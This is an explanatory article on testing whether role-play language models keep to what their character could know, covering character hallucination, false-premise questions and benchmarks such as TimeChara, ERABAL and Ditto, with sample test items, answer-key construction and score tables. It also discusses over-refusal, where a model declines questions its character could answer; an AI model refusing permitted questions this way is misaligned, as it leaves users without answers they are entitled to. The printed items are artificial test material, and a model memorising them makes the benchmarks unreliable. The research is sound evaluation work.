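# Boundary-case tests for role-play language models: questions at the edge of a character's knowledge and questions with false premises

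## Role-play models and the limits of what a character knows

Boundary-case tests for role-play language models check whether a model speaking as a character keeps to what that character could know. A role-play model is a language model instructed or trained to speak as a particular character, such as a wizard from a novel or a guard in a video game. Its training text covers far more than the character could have learned, so the model can easily give answers that the character could not. The character's knowledge boundary separates what the character could know at the moment of speaking from what it could not. Testers probe this boundary with boundary queries, which are user messages that fall at or just beyond it, or that contradict a fact about the character.

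### Profiles and uses

Most developers create a character with text alone. They write a description, called a character profile, and put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. A profile can be very short. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a prompt in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, plays a survey participant described only by a few attributes such as age, religion and household income. Game developers tend to write more. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed template that the Chinese company Kuaishou uses to build game characters. The template has fields for the character's identity, past, speaking style, personality and relationship with the player, and ends with sample dialogue. Another field, "Abilities and Knowledge Boundaries",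 covers what the character knows and what lies beyond its expertise. Whoever fills in that field has to guess which questions players will ask, and a few lines cannot cover them all.

The other approach is to train a model to play a character. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They had another language model expand a profile of each character, taken from Wikipedia where a page existed, into 1,400 to 2,200 scenes from the character's life, then trained each copy on its character's scenes.

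The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) lists game characters, virtual presenters, tutoring and psychological companionship among the uses of role-play models. Researchers also use these models as stand-ins for people. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, a role-play model plays the user, writing the request from a profile and answering the agent's questions in character. The best-known consumer service is probably Character.AI, where people create characters and talk with them. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer, and that the platform was still running.

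Demand for role-play is large, though hard to measure. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. In mid-2025, role-play made up more than half of the use there of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The figure comes from one platform, whose own staff wrote the study with an investment firm. The role-play category also includes adult content, and an automatic classifier labelled a sample of about 0.25% of prompts.

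Many of these uses depend on the character not knowing certain things. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, points to deduction and stealth games, where a secret has to stay secret, and to simulations of how information spreads, where an agent should act only on what it could have learned. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a fan who is waiting for a new television version of Harry Potter and would like to talk to Harry without hearing how the story ends.

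### Character hallucination

In work on language models, "hallucination" usually means that a model states something false. A role-play model can also fail by stating something true that its character could not know. Shao and colleagues call this character hallucination. In their example, a user asks a person from ancient Rome how to write Python code. The Roman should be confused, so a model that replies with working code has broken character, even though the code is correct. Standard role-play benchmarks that mainly score style and consistency of persona can miss such failures, because the model may still sound like a Roman.

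Shao and colleagues tried to fix this problem through training. They added "protective" scenes, in which another figure presses the character about things it should not know and the character responds with bewilderment. They report that a small number of these scenes was enough for the model to feign ignorance on new questions too. The underlying knowledge stayed in the model. Three years later, in *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) still found that models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave answers that the character could not have known.

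The term "character hallucination" has also widened since 2023. Ahn and colleagues require a character to remember its own past correctly as well as to be ignorant of what it never learned. In this broader sense, the term covers any reply that shows knowledge or experience the character should not have, or that gets the character's history wrong.

### Parametric and contextual knowledge

A role-play model draws on two kinds of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Contextual knowledge is what its prompt contains, including the character profile and the scene. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*. His profile describes him, roughly, as powerful but not omnipotent, which is contextual knowledge. The profile doesn't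 include the names of Harry Potter's parents, so if the model playing Gandalf gives them, it learned them in training.

Both the model's parameters and its prompt can supply facts that the character should not have. A Roman character's knowledge of Python, for example, comes from the parameters. In a game, such facts often come from the prompt, because the software records the whole scene and passes that record to a model that speaks for only one of the people in it. As Zhang describes, the prompt may then contain a full conversation along with a note that the character could not hear it.

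The information that marks the boundary of a character's knowledge can come from the character's profile or from what the model learned in training. When a user asks Gandalf how to become as omnipotent as he is, the profile alone is enough to show that the premise is false. When a user asks whether he was present as Goldberry said farewell to Frodo, the profile doesn't help, and the model needs to have learned the novel's plot well enough to place Gandalf elsewhere.

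In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) preferred to reduce the influence of parametric knowledge rather than remove it. They argued against having the character speak only from a script, because a role-play model needs some parametric knowledge to say anything informative.

### Whose knowledge is at the edge

Research on the limits of language models usually asks whether a model recognises what it does not know. Han and colleagues stress that in role-play, the limits of the character's knowledge are what matter. A fact may be known to only the model, only the character, both or neither. In the table below, a model "knows" a fact if it can draw on it from training or the prompt.

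| | The character knows | The character does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows | A user asks Gandalf how he felt when he first saw Frodo. He should answer. | A user asks Shakespeare who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. He should have no idea. |
| The model does not know | A user asks a game character about the history of its own world, which was not in the model's training text. The character should answer, but the model cannot. | A user asks a character about a remark it could not hear, and the prompt holds only noise in place of the words. The character should say that it did not catch them. |

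The bottom row is about missing information. Wang and colleagues found the left-hand case when they tested an 8-billion-parameter model on facts about their game's world. It answered 1.9% of the questions correctly before they trained it on dialogues set in that world, and 38.1% after. A character that is vague about its home town is a defect in a game, but the remedy is to supply the facts. The right-hand case is useful mainly as a check. When Zhang replaced overheard speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies contained the fact that the speech would have revealed, so models were not just guessing it.

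Most boundary tests target the top right cell, where the model has learned a fact that the character would not know. This is the only cell where the model has information to leave out. A model speaking as Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, can say that a custodian called Mr. Shaibel taught her the game, but the same model speaking as Shakespeare should not. If the character were obscure, the tester could not interpret an "I don't know", because the model might lack the fact. Ahn and colleagues chose *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* partly because language models have learned those books so thoroughly. Their results therefore describe famous characters, and a model may behave differently with a character newly invented for a game.

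### Kinds of limit

A character can be unaware of a fact for several reasons. The simplest is that the fact belongs to another fictional world. Liu and colleagues ask a model playing Gandalf who murdered Harry Potter's parents, and the right reply is that he has never heard of these people.

A fact can also belong to a later point in the character's story. Ahn and colleagues ask Harry Potter "Who is your wife?" in his first year at school, when he is eleven and many years from marrying Ginny Weasley. They consider questions from within one story harder than asking Beethoven about Python. That seems right, since the character will eventually meet every name in such a question, and nothing in the wording looks foreign.

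A character may also not know about an event in their own world because they were somewhere else when it happened. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes correctly deduces a commissionaire's background at Baker Street, but Inspector Lestrade was not in the room and so should not be able to confirm the deduction.

Even a character who is in the room may not know what was said. In one of Zhang's scenes, a character who speaks no Spanish stands near two mechanics as they say, in Spanish, that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. The character can report that the two were talking, but a model that mentions the mirror has used information the character couldn't understand. The same limit applies to speech that is too far away to hear. A biography of the character is little use here,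 because what the character knows depends on the scene and can change from one minute to the next.

A false claim about the character's own life calls for a different response. When a message takes such a claim for granted, the claim is called a false premise, or in some papers counterfactual information. Ahn and colleagues, for example, ask first-year Harry how he became a Slytherin, when he actually joined Gryffindor, a rival house at his school. Harry knows which house he is in, so he should correct the user; saying "I don't know" would be as wrong as playing along. In *ERABAL*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw a character's knowledge as a circle. Questions of this sort fall inside the edge or close to it, and questions the character should turn away fall outside.

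Finally, a message can put the character in a situation at odds with its temperament. Ahn and colleagues describe Harry as selfless and immensely loyal to his friends. If a user offers him a reward for betraying Ron, the character has all the information it needs, and the test is whether it reacts as Harry would. This limit is looser than the others because people in novels do not behave uniformly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues point out that in the first Holmes story, the detective greets Watson excitedly over an experiment and a moment later is coolly deducing his military past. Ahn and colleagues accordingly mark a character's knowledge as right or wrong but rate its personality on a scale from 1 to 7.

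### Judges, controls and refusals

Characters usually reply in free text, and scoring thousands of replies by hand is slow, so many testers have another language model, called an LLM judge, score them. Many also include answerable controls, matched questions that the character can and should answer. Ahn and colleagues, for instance, ask both Ron and Hermione whether they saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas, when Ron was present but Hermione was not. These controls reveal over-refusal, in which a model declines a question that its character could answer. If a test had only questions beyond the character's knowledge, a model that always claimed not to know would get full marks.

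## Fixing what the character knows at a chosen moment

Whether "I don't know" is a good reply depends on when the character is speaking. Harry Potter has never heard of Dobby in his first year at school, but he should be able to say who Dobby is by Halloween of his second year. A tester therefore has to establish what the character knows at a given moment before writing any questions, which would be slow to do by hand for thousands of questions. Ahn and colleagues automated most of this work for TimeChara, a benchmark of 10,895 items that places 14 characters from four series of novels at chosen moments in their stories. The answer key is based largely on which chapter each event happens in and who was there.

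### From a scene to an answer key

Ahn and colleagues first collected scenes from four series. For Harry Potter, they used 1,037 scenes that other researchers had already selected by hand. For each of the other three series, they had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, pick out about 300 scenes with dialogue. They then had GPT-4 summarize each scene's event in one sentence and list the people physically present. One such event is Harry and Ron's journey to Hogwarts in an enchanted car, after they could not get through the barrier at King's Cross station.

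The researchers read the 1,957 summaries and kept 1,643, rejecting any event that a reader could not place at a single moment. For instance, Harry's struggle to cast spells with a blackthorn wand recurs through the story, so a reader could not place it before or after a given date.

Next, the researchers chose when the characters would speak. Harry, Ron and Hermione can speak on 1 September, at Halloween, at Christmas or at the end of a school year. Frodo's moments include Bilbo's farewell party and Shelob's lair. The researchers noted the book and chapter of each moment and ended up with 219 pairings of a character with a point in the story.

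The pipeline makes each item by combining an event with one of these pairings and comparing their chapter numbers. If the event comes later, it lies in the character's future. If it comes earlier, the list of people present shows whether the character was there. The pipeline then writes the result as a label for the LLM judge. For the car journey, the label states that first-year Harry should not know of the event or say anything that reveals it.

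The second half of that label matters because a denial can give a secret away. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a language model narrating an interactive version of *Toy Story*. At a point when Woody had never heard of Buzz, the model wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear."

Mistakes in the lists carry over into an answer key built this way. If a list leaves out someone who was in the scene, the pipeline labels that character absent, and a correct reply counts as wrong. Ahn and colleagues judged 97% of the lists correct, while outside annotators, checking 100 items, accepted 92%. Chapter order can also differ from the order of events. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) also went by chapter in *ArcANE*, a test of how characters change over a novel, and they note that a strongly nonlinear novel would need a separate timeline first.

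### Four types of item

The car journey can produce an item of every type. The table shows Ahn and colleagues' examples and the number of items of each type in the full benchmark.

| Type | Who is speaking | Question | Suitable reply | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Harry, end of first year | "Tell me your feelings when" the event happened | He does not know what the user means | 2,923 |
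| Past-absence | Hermione, Halloween of second year | The same | She was not there | 1,886 |
| Past-presence | Ron, Halloween of second year | The same | He was there, and describes it correctly | 3,459 |
| Past-only | Harry, end of second year | "Why did Harry and Ron use the enchanted car to get to Hogwarts?" | They could not get through the barrier | 1,379 |
| Past-only, altered | Harry, end of second year | "Why did Harry and Ron consider swimming to Hogwarts?" | They did not; they flew | 1,248 |

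Past-only items test general knowledge of earlier events, whether or not the character took part. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these questions from the event summaries. For questions about presence and absence, the researchers used 18 fixed templates, such as "Did you see the moment when" followed by the summary. Future items include both GPT-written and template questions.

The templates make future items harder than they may look. A user who asks first-year Harry how he felt during the car journey has already told him that it happened, so the model can fail without revealing anything, just by answering as if Harry remembered it.

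A past-absence item allows a character to know about an event she missed. Hermione was not in the car, but her friends could have told her about the journey by Halloween, and the label allows her to talk about it. She fails if she claims to have been there or gets the facts wrong. These items therefore show whether a model falsely claims that a character was present, but they show little about whether it can withhold facts from a character who was elsewhere. *Staying In Character*, by Tang and colleagues, also fixes a point in the story for each question, but it records which characters could have learned each fact.

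For the altered questions, GPT-4 Turbo changed one detail of a true event, such as the person, object or place, and then wrote a question that assumed the change was true. Ahn and colleagues limited these to past-only items because the other types would have no clear answer. First-year Harry cannot correct a false account of the car journey because he does not know the true one. It is also unclear what a character should say when asked about attending an event that never took place.

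### Why the character's own story is harder

Everything in a question about the car journey fits Harry's world, so a model playing first-year Harry has to recall when the journey happens in the seven-book story and compare that with the moment at which he is speaking.

Earlier tests rarely required a character's knowledge to be fixed at a chosen moment. Ahn and colleagues sorted the 1,307 questions that Shao and colleagues had used to test their trained characters and found only 57 about a character's future, all from a different era or story.

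They also tested whether the time between the character's present and the event matters. They took 15 questions about the later part of the last Harry Potter book and put them to models playing Harry or Hermione at the start of each of the seven school years. GPT-4 Turbo handled all 15 correctly when the event was four or more years away, and 14 when it was one to three years away. At the start of the final year, with the events only months away, it handled seven correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, fell from seven to one over the same range.

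The questions stayed the same, so the fall comes from distance. The near-perfect scores further out may be partly due to the choice of questions, because the climax of a series is easy to recognise as late. In the main test below, GPT-4 Turbo passed only 19 of 50 future items from Harry Potter. The pipeline chose each speaking moment at random from all those before the event, so many of the gaps between the two were probably longer than a year.

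### Results on 600 items

Ahn and colleagues ran their main test in 2024 on a sample of 600 items: 200 future, 100 past-absence, 100 past-presence and 200 past-only. Half of the past-only items were altered. In the prompt, they named the character and the moment and told the model not to mention anything after that moment. They added that a character who was not present at an event would probably not know about it. GPT-4 Turbo was given each item's label and judged the reply right or wrong.

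The table gives the percentage of correct replies. "Hints" and "retrieval" refer to additions to the prompt, explained below.

| Model and method | Future | Past-absence | Past-presence | Past-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o, hints | 94.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions only | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, hints | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 |
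| GPT-4 Turbo, plain retrieval | 33.5 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, retrieval with a cut-off | 50.0 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hints | 47.5 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | 44.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B, hints | 55.0 | 81.0 | 57.0 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, failed more than half of the future items despite the explicit instruction. It did far better when the character had been at the event. GPT-3.5 Turbo was even more lopsided, scoring 91% on presence and 33% on absence. A model that assumed its character had been everywhere would produce much the same pattern, so a high presence score alone is weak evidence that a model tracks what its character has experienced.

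GPT-4 Turbo answered 74% of the true past-only questions correctly but only 44% of the altered ones, a difference that combined past-only scores don't show.

General prompting methods did little to improve GPT-4 Turbo's score on future items. The score stayed between 47% and 48.5% when Ahn and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, showed it four worked examples, or had it revise its own replies.

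### Separate steps for time and attendance

In the method that did help, which Ahn and colleagues call Narrative-Experts, the model works out which book and chapter the event comes from before it replies in character. It does this in response to a separate prompt containing the question. A program then compares that chapter with the moment chosen for the character. If the event is later, the program adds a hint to the role-play prompt that the question concerns the character's future and that the model should not answer it.

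If the event happened before the chosen moment, the model gets a second prompt to list everyone in the scene. If the character is not listed, the hint is that the character was not there and should not imply having been there.

With these hints, GPT-4o's score on future items rose from 46% to 94.5%. Ahn and colleagues also measured how often the other three models got each separate step right, which makes the cause of the original failures easier to see. GPT-4 Turbo correctly identified 83.5% of future events as future when that was its only task, but handled 46.5% of them properly in character with instructions alone. It evidently had enough information about the plot to avoid many of its mistakes, but did not use it when speaking as the character.

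In many cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correct hint in its prompt but contradicted it. When the researchers also gave it passages from the books, its time step identified 89.5% of future events, but only 46% of its in-character replies were right. Without those passages, the time step of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, identified only 30.5% of future events, so the model usually had no correct hint to follow.

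It is less clear which part of the hint helped the stronger models. The hint gives a judgment about the date, but it also repeats the rule against mentioning later events and applies it to the current question. None of the methods that Ahn and colleagues compared gives the model that reminder without the judgment.

With the hints, however, GPT-4o's presence score fell from 90% to 83%, though a difference of seven points on 100 items could be partly chance. The scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral fell by five and six points, and GPT-4 Turbo's did not change. Ahn and colleagues attribute such losses to mistakes in the separate steps. If the time step wrongly places a past event in the future, the character denies something it lived through. GPT-4 Turbo made this mistake in the time step on 5.5% of past items.

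For attendance, the hints raised GPT-4o's score from 74% to 84% and Mistral's from 53% to 81%. This suggests that models often don't check who was in a scene, even when they can work it out.

### Why plain retrieval made future items worse

Developers often try to reduce factual errors with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of texts and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Ahn and colleagues added up to six paragraphs from the novels. With these paragraphs, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 59% to 72% on past-only items but fell from 46.5% to 33.5% on future items.

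Retrieval selects text that resembles the question. If a user asks first-year Harry about the enchanted car, the best match is a scene he has not reached yet. The model might have left what happens in that scene unused in its parametric knowledge, but retrieval makes it contextual knowledge by placing it beside the question. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their multiple-choice test, where plain retrieval cut correct refusals from 38.2% to 10.0%.

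One remedy is to search only the text up to the character's moment. For GPT-4 Turbo, this cut-off brought the future score back up to 50%, barely above the result with no retrieval. Even when later chapters are left out of the prompt, the model can still draw on what it learned about them in training.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Living the Novel*, report a much larger benefit. They built characters from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and asked 100 questions about events after a fixed early point in the story. Systems that could search the whole novel, and GPT-4o with only a description of the character, averaged between 26.8% and 42.2%. When the search covered only the text up to that point, the average was 87.2%, or 90.8% with additional training for each character.

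The small model may have remembered less of Verne's plot than GPT-4 Turbo did of Harry Potter, and so depended more on the passages it received. The test also had no answerable control questions, so it could not detect over-refusal.

### A limit set by the date of death

For real people, a date can replace the chapter numbers. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked each figure who was president of the United States in a given year, from 30 years before the figure's death to 30 years after. They also asked for presidents by number, such as the 41st. The character should answer questions about years up to the year of death and decline questions about later years.

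The researchers recorded separately whether a reply declined and whether it gave an answer, because some did both. A model playing Marie Curie, asked who the 46th US president was, said she did not know, then asked her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden.

Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7% of questions about the years after the character's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model, declined 9.6%. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano each declined less than 3%. Llama still gave an answer to 93.8% of the questions, including 60% of those it had declined.

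The prompt instructed the models to play the role and output only the answer. It did not mention that the character's knowledge should end at death, so these figures do not show that models break a rule they have been given. Bai and colleagues accept that some users may want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics, and they leave open which behaviour is better.

Llama and Claude shifted gradually from answering to declining over the years around the death, which suggests that they had no sharp limit. A model that applied a sharp limit at the wrong year would have switched abruptly. TimeChara's questions about future events were likewise harder when the event was closer to the character's chosen moment.

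To look for a cause, Bai and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. In Llama, a probe predicted whether a person was dead or alive almost perfectly when the researchers asked the model for information about that person. When they told the model to be that person, accuracy fell to about 85%. Other probes predicted whether the person was alive in a particular year, and they were less accurate the closer that year was to the person's death, with or without role-play.

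When the researchers directly asked Llama's characters for the year of their death, 84% of the answers were correct, compared with about 91% when they asked about the same people without role-play. The model could therefore often give the date, but less reliably in character. However, a probe shows only what a simple classifier can read in the model's activations, and does not prove that this is why the model declined too rarely.

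A second experiment partly supports the explanation. Bai and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state the year of death, forbid later knowledge and tell the model to compare the two dates before replying. Llama then declined about 94% of questions about the years after death, and Gemma's rate rose by 66 percentage points. As with the hints in TimeChara, an explicit comparison seems to help, but the earlier prompt had not forbidden later knowledge, so either change could explain the gain.

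Role-play also made the models less accurate on the questions they did answer. All four named every president correctly outside role-play. In character, Llama's accuracy fell to 92%, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano lost about eight points each, while Claude hardly changed. With the stricter prompt, Llama's accuracy fell another 6.5 points and Gemma's another 8.1.

On yes-or-no questions about when works of art appeared, Llama's score dropped from 85% to 38.6%, which is worse than random guessing. Some of that drop may come from a flaw in the scoring. If a work appeared after the character's death, "no" could be a reasonable reply in character even when the true answer is yes.

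### Later models and indirect knowledge

Tests on later models use other designs, so their scores are not directly comparable with TimeChara's. These tests do show that an answer key is incomplete if it lists only the events a character should not mention, because an event after the chosen moment can influence a reply without being mentioned in it.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) studies this outside role-play by telling models to behave as if their knowledge stopped at a certain date. One of its prompts, as quoted in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), sets a date when the model's memory ends and asks it to assume that it never learned anything later. When asked directly about facts that had changed after the cutoff, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time.

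The result was very different when the later event only influenced the answer. A model whose knowledge is set to end in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it cannot know that the pandemic will delay them. The three models answered only about 19.2% of such questions correctly. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 scored about 50% and DeepSeek-R1 about 71%. However, these questions offered two answers to choose from, and a character speaking freely has more ways to make a mistake.

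In fiction, later events also change how a character behaves. Song and colleagues describe a scenario in which a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later. Harry should refuse early in the series and agree near the end, although neither reply has to mention anything that happened in between. An LLM judge scored replies from 1 to 100 against a reference for each stage of the story.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, scored 52.4 when given only the character and the chapter. It scored 52.1 with added context in TimeChara's format and 62.4 with an outline of how the character had changed up to that chapter. The difference is unsurprising because TimeChara's hints cover what to leave unsaid and contain nothing about how the character would act. The same automatic pipeline produced both the outline and the reference replies, which probably favoured the outline.

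## Writing questions that hide a false premise

Some of TimeChara's questions contain a false detail, as when a user asks Harry why he and Ron considered swimming to Hogwarts. These questions are short and factual, so little in them distracts from the false detail. In ordinary conversation, people often mention false details in passing. ERABAL, a method Tang and colleagues published in 2024, produces these more casual messages. It alters a fact from a character's profile and has a language model write a remark that assumes the altered version. Tang and colleagues built it mainly to produce training data, and made 16,932 dialogues for 190 characters. They used the same process to make a test set of 500 dialogues with 90 characters.

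### From a fact to a query

ERABAL builds a conversation turn by turn from a long description of the character, such as a Wikipedia article. It uses GPT-4 with a different prompt for each step.

In the first step, GPT-4, acting as the planner, chooses whether the next turn will be ordinary or a boundary turn. Ordinary turns are small talk that keeps the conversation coherent. The pattern recommended in the prompt is one to three ordinary rounds, until the role is established, followed by boundary turns. About 65% of all turns were boundary turns.

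The topic manager then chooses a subject, such as sport, family or past experiences. Its prompt includes a record of earlier topics and an instruction to keep changing the subject.

On a boundary turn, GPT-4 picks a fact from the description that suits the topic and writes a false version of it. In response to a separate prompt containing the false version and the topic, GPT-4 then writes a message that works the falsehood into the chat. It has instructions not to make the test obvious.

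Finally, GPT-4 writes two replies in character, one faithful to the original fact and one that accepts the altered fact. Tang and colleagues use these pairs to train models to prefer the faithful reply. GPT-4 sometimes writes the wrong kind of reply, so another prompt, the verifier, compares each reply with the character's description and labels it consistent or inconsistent. The verifier checks only the replies, and no other automatic step checks that the user's message contains the false claim.

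One example in the prompts turns a fact about the character into a user message with a false premise. The topic is education, and the character has just married and has no children. In the altered version, the character has children. The user then says, "I think you've been very successful in educating your children," and asks the character to share some experiences. The compliment implies that the character has children without stating it.

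A faithful reply would say that the couple have just married and have no children yet, while an unfaithful one might describe how the character got the children to do their homework. A model could also offer general thoughts on education without saying whether the couple have children, but the request for the character's own experiences makes that harder.

Tang and colleagues compared this process with a single prompt that asked GPT-4 to do everything at once. They measured variety partly by the share of words that were not repeats. The full process scored 0.751, but only 0.411 without the topic manager. The single prompt scored 0.457. The separate steps evidently make the conversations more varied, but this measure doesn't show whether they hide the false claims any better.

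### Why an open claim is too easy

The prompts also include a bad version of each example. For the newly married character, the user asks why they don't hurry up and have a child. Tang and colleagues reject this question as too simple because it mentions that the character has no children. A model that knew nothing about the character could reply correctly by accepting what the user said. All five bad examples state the true fact in this way.

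A message that openly contradicts the fact, such as asking the newly married character "Is it true that you have three children?", doesn't give the answer away, but it does tell the model what to check. With the compliment, the model has to notice the false claim while the user is asking for something else.

Research on general assistants supports this distinction. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, collected 216 false claims circulating online and had GPT-4 write two messages per claim in each of five forms. One form is a direct question about whether the claim is true. The other four state the claim as background, presuppose it without stating it, put it in a personal story, or surround it with plausible supporting detail. For example, a user might presuppose that 5G emits harmful radiation by asking how far from a tower it is safe to live.

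All 15 models that Guo and colleagues tested had substantially more trouble with the implicit claims than with the explicit ones. Knowing more about a claim did not necessarily help a model challenge it, which suggests that part of the difficulty is noticing that there is something to challenge. Some of the real messages in the benchmark involved role-play, but the false claims were about the real world, not a character's life, so the gap could be larger or smaller for claims about a character.

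People send language models messages that hide a false premise. Guo and colleagues searched more than 26,000 real conversations with language models and found 309 user messages containing misinformation. The false claim was implicit in 200 of them.

How firmly a user asserts a false claim also affects whether a model challenges it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 13,000 claims. Each claim was worded at five levels of firmness, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Even when the models reasoned before answering, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

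The strongest messages state the false claim openly, so they are difficult for a different reason than the compliment about the children. Some of the difficulty may come from the task, since a request for a supporting article invites agreement more than a question does. To compare two characters, a tester should therefore word the queries for both equally firmly and hide the false claims equally well. Otherwise, a difference in wording could be mistaken for a difference in how well the model knows the characters.

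### Temperament, values, era and achievements

The prompts contain four more examples, each based on a different kind of fact.

| What the message tests | True fact | Altered fact | Recommended message | Rejected message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | The character is irritable | The character is good-tempered | The user let a large person jump the queue at the supermarket | The user advises the character to work on their bad temper |
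| Values | The character wants to destroy the world | The character is helpful | The user is happy after helping an old lady cross the street | The user calls the character a bad person who wants to destroy the world |
| Era | The character lives in ancient Greece | The character can travel by plane | The user admires the character's travels on foot and asks why they never fly | The user asks whether someone living in ancient Greece has been to Rome |
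| Own achievements | The character proposed the theory of relativity | Someone else proposed it | The user asks if the character has heard of relativity and calls its author a genius | The user praises the character for proposing it |

The question about planes is most like the one about children, because both assume something untrue of the character, but the right reply is different. A newly married person can say that they have no children. An ancient Greek can't explain that planes have not been invented yet, so the character should be puzzled by the word.

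In the message about relativity, the user implies that someone other than Einstein devised the theory but states nothing false, since its author may well have been a genius. A model playing Einstein should claim the theory as his own, perhaps with a joke about the compliment. If it only agrees that the author must have been remarkable, a judge would have to decide whether the model was portraying Einstein as modest or had missed the implication.

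In the other two messages, the user describes their own day and makes no claim about the character. The altered fact appears only in the tester's notes. These messages test whether the reaction fits the character. An irritable character might say that the user should have shouted at the queue-jumper, but might also agree that it was wise not to start a fight with someone that size. A villain could sneer at the good deed or pretend to admire it. A scale suits such replies better than a mark of right or wrong, as it does for personality in TimeChara.

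Tang and colleagues also tell GPT-4 to avoid questions and hide the trap in a statement. For example, instead of asking whether the character has ever taken a high-speed train, the user should say that they recently took one to Russia and it was very fast. This removes the hint that the character may never have seen such a train. It also gives the character less reason to respond to that detail, so a vague reply becomes more natural. Despite the instruction, the recommended messages about children, planes and relativity contain questions. Of the five recommended messages, only these three imply something false about the character.

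### Questions meant for another character

An earlier method, Ditto, uses pairs of characters instead of altered facts. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, collected 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata, and paired them at random. They gave a language model both profiles and asked for three questions that one character could answer but the other could not, with an explanation for each. The questions had to fit the first character's background but go beyond the second's era, genre, occupation, age or knowledge.

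The second character then receives a question meant for the first. In one example, the user asks Alice, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, about the television series *Family Guy*. In another, the user asks Harry Potter how to implement quicksort, a method for sorting data, in Python. The character should decline and explain why in their own voice.

This method is easy to apply to thousands of characters. It also gives each question a possible answerable control, because the first character should be able to answer it. But random pairs often come from different worlds or centuries, and a single word such as "Python" may reveal the mismatch. Rejecting the question then requires only a rough idea of who the character is, while replying correctly to the compliment about the children requires knowledge of a particular fact about the character's life.

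Tang and colleagues describe Ditto's questions as coarse. In the 2024 tests by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 85% for handling questions beyond the character's knowledge, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 91%. Those scores are weak evidence of how either model would respond to a false claim about its own character, which it should correct.

Some later evaluations score the two abilities separately. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) tests its models on RAIDEN, a role-play benchmark with one score for knowledge that contradicts the character's script and another for the limits of what the character knows.

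Random pairing can also produce bad questions, because the two characters may share a world or the question may be so general that both could answer it. Lu and colleagues had people check 400 questions written by four versions of the model Qwen, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Half of the questions were suitable for the character and half were meant for another. The larger versions wrote more questions that met the requirements, but even the largest made noticeable errors. For their test set, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo instead and had people label every question according to what the character could know.

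### What the human check found

Tang and colleagues had three annotators with graduate degrees check a random 10% of ERABAL's dialogues. The annotators found all of these dialogues fluent. They judged the boundary query relevant to the character in 94% of cases. The query implied the false claim in 80% of cases and hid it completely in 74%.

Since a message can only hide a false claim that it implies, about 74 of every 100 cases hid the claim, 6 made it too openly, and 20 did not make it at all. Tang and colleagues consider this reasonable given how hard the task is. They argue that the failures do no harm in training because those dialogues become ordinary role-play.

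That is plausible when a model learns only from good replies, since an ordinary remark with an in-character reply is still a useful training example. The preference pairs are more concerning. When GPT-4 writes the replies, it is told that the user's message contains a specific piece of false information. If the message does not contain it, the "faithful" reply may correct something the user never said. Training on such pairs could teach a model to contradict people for no reason.

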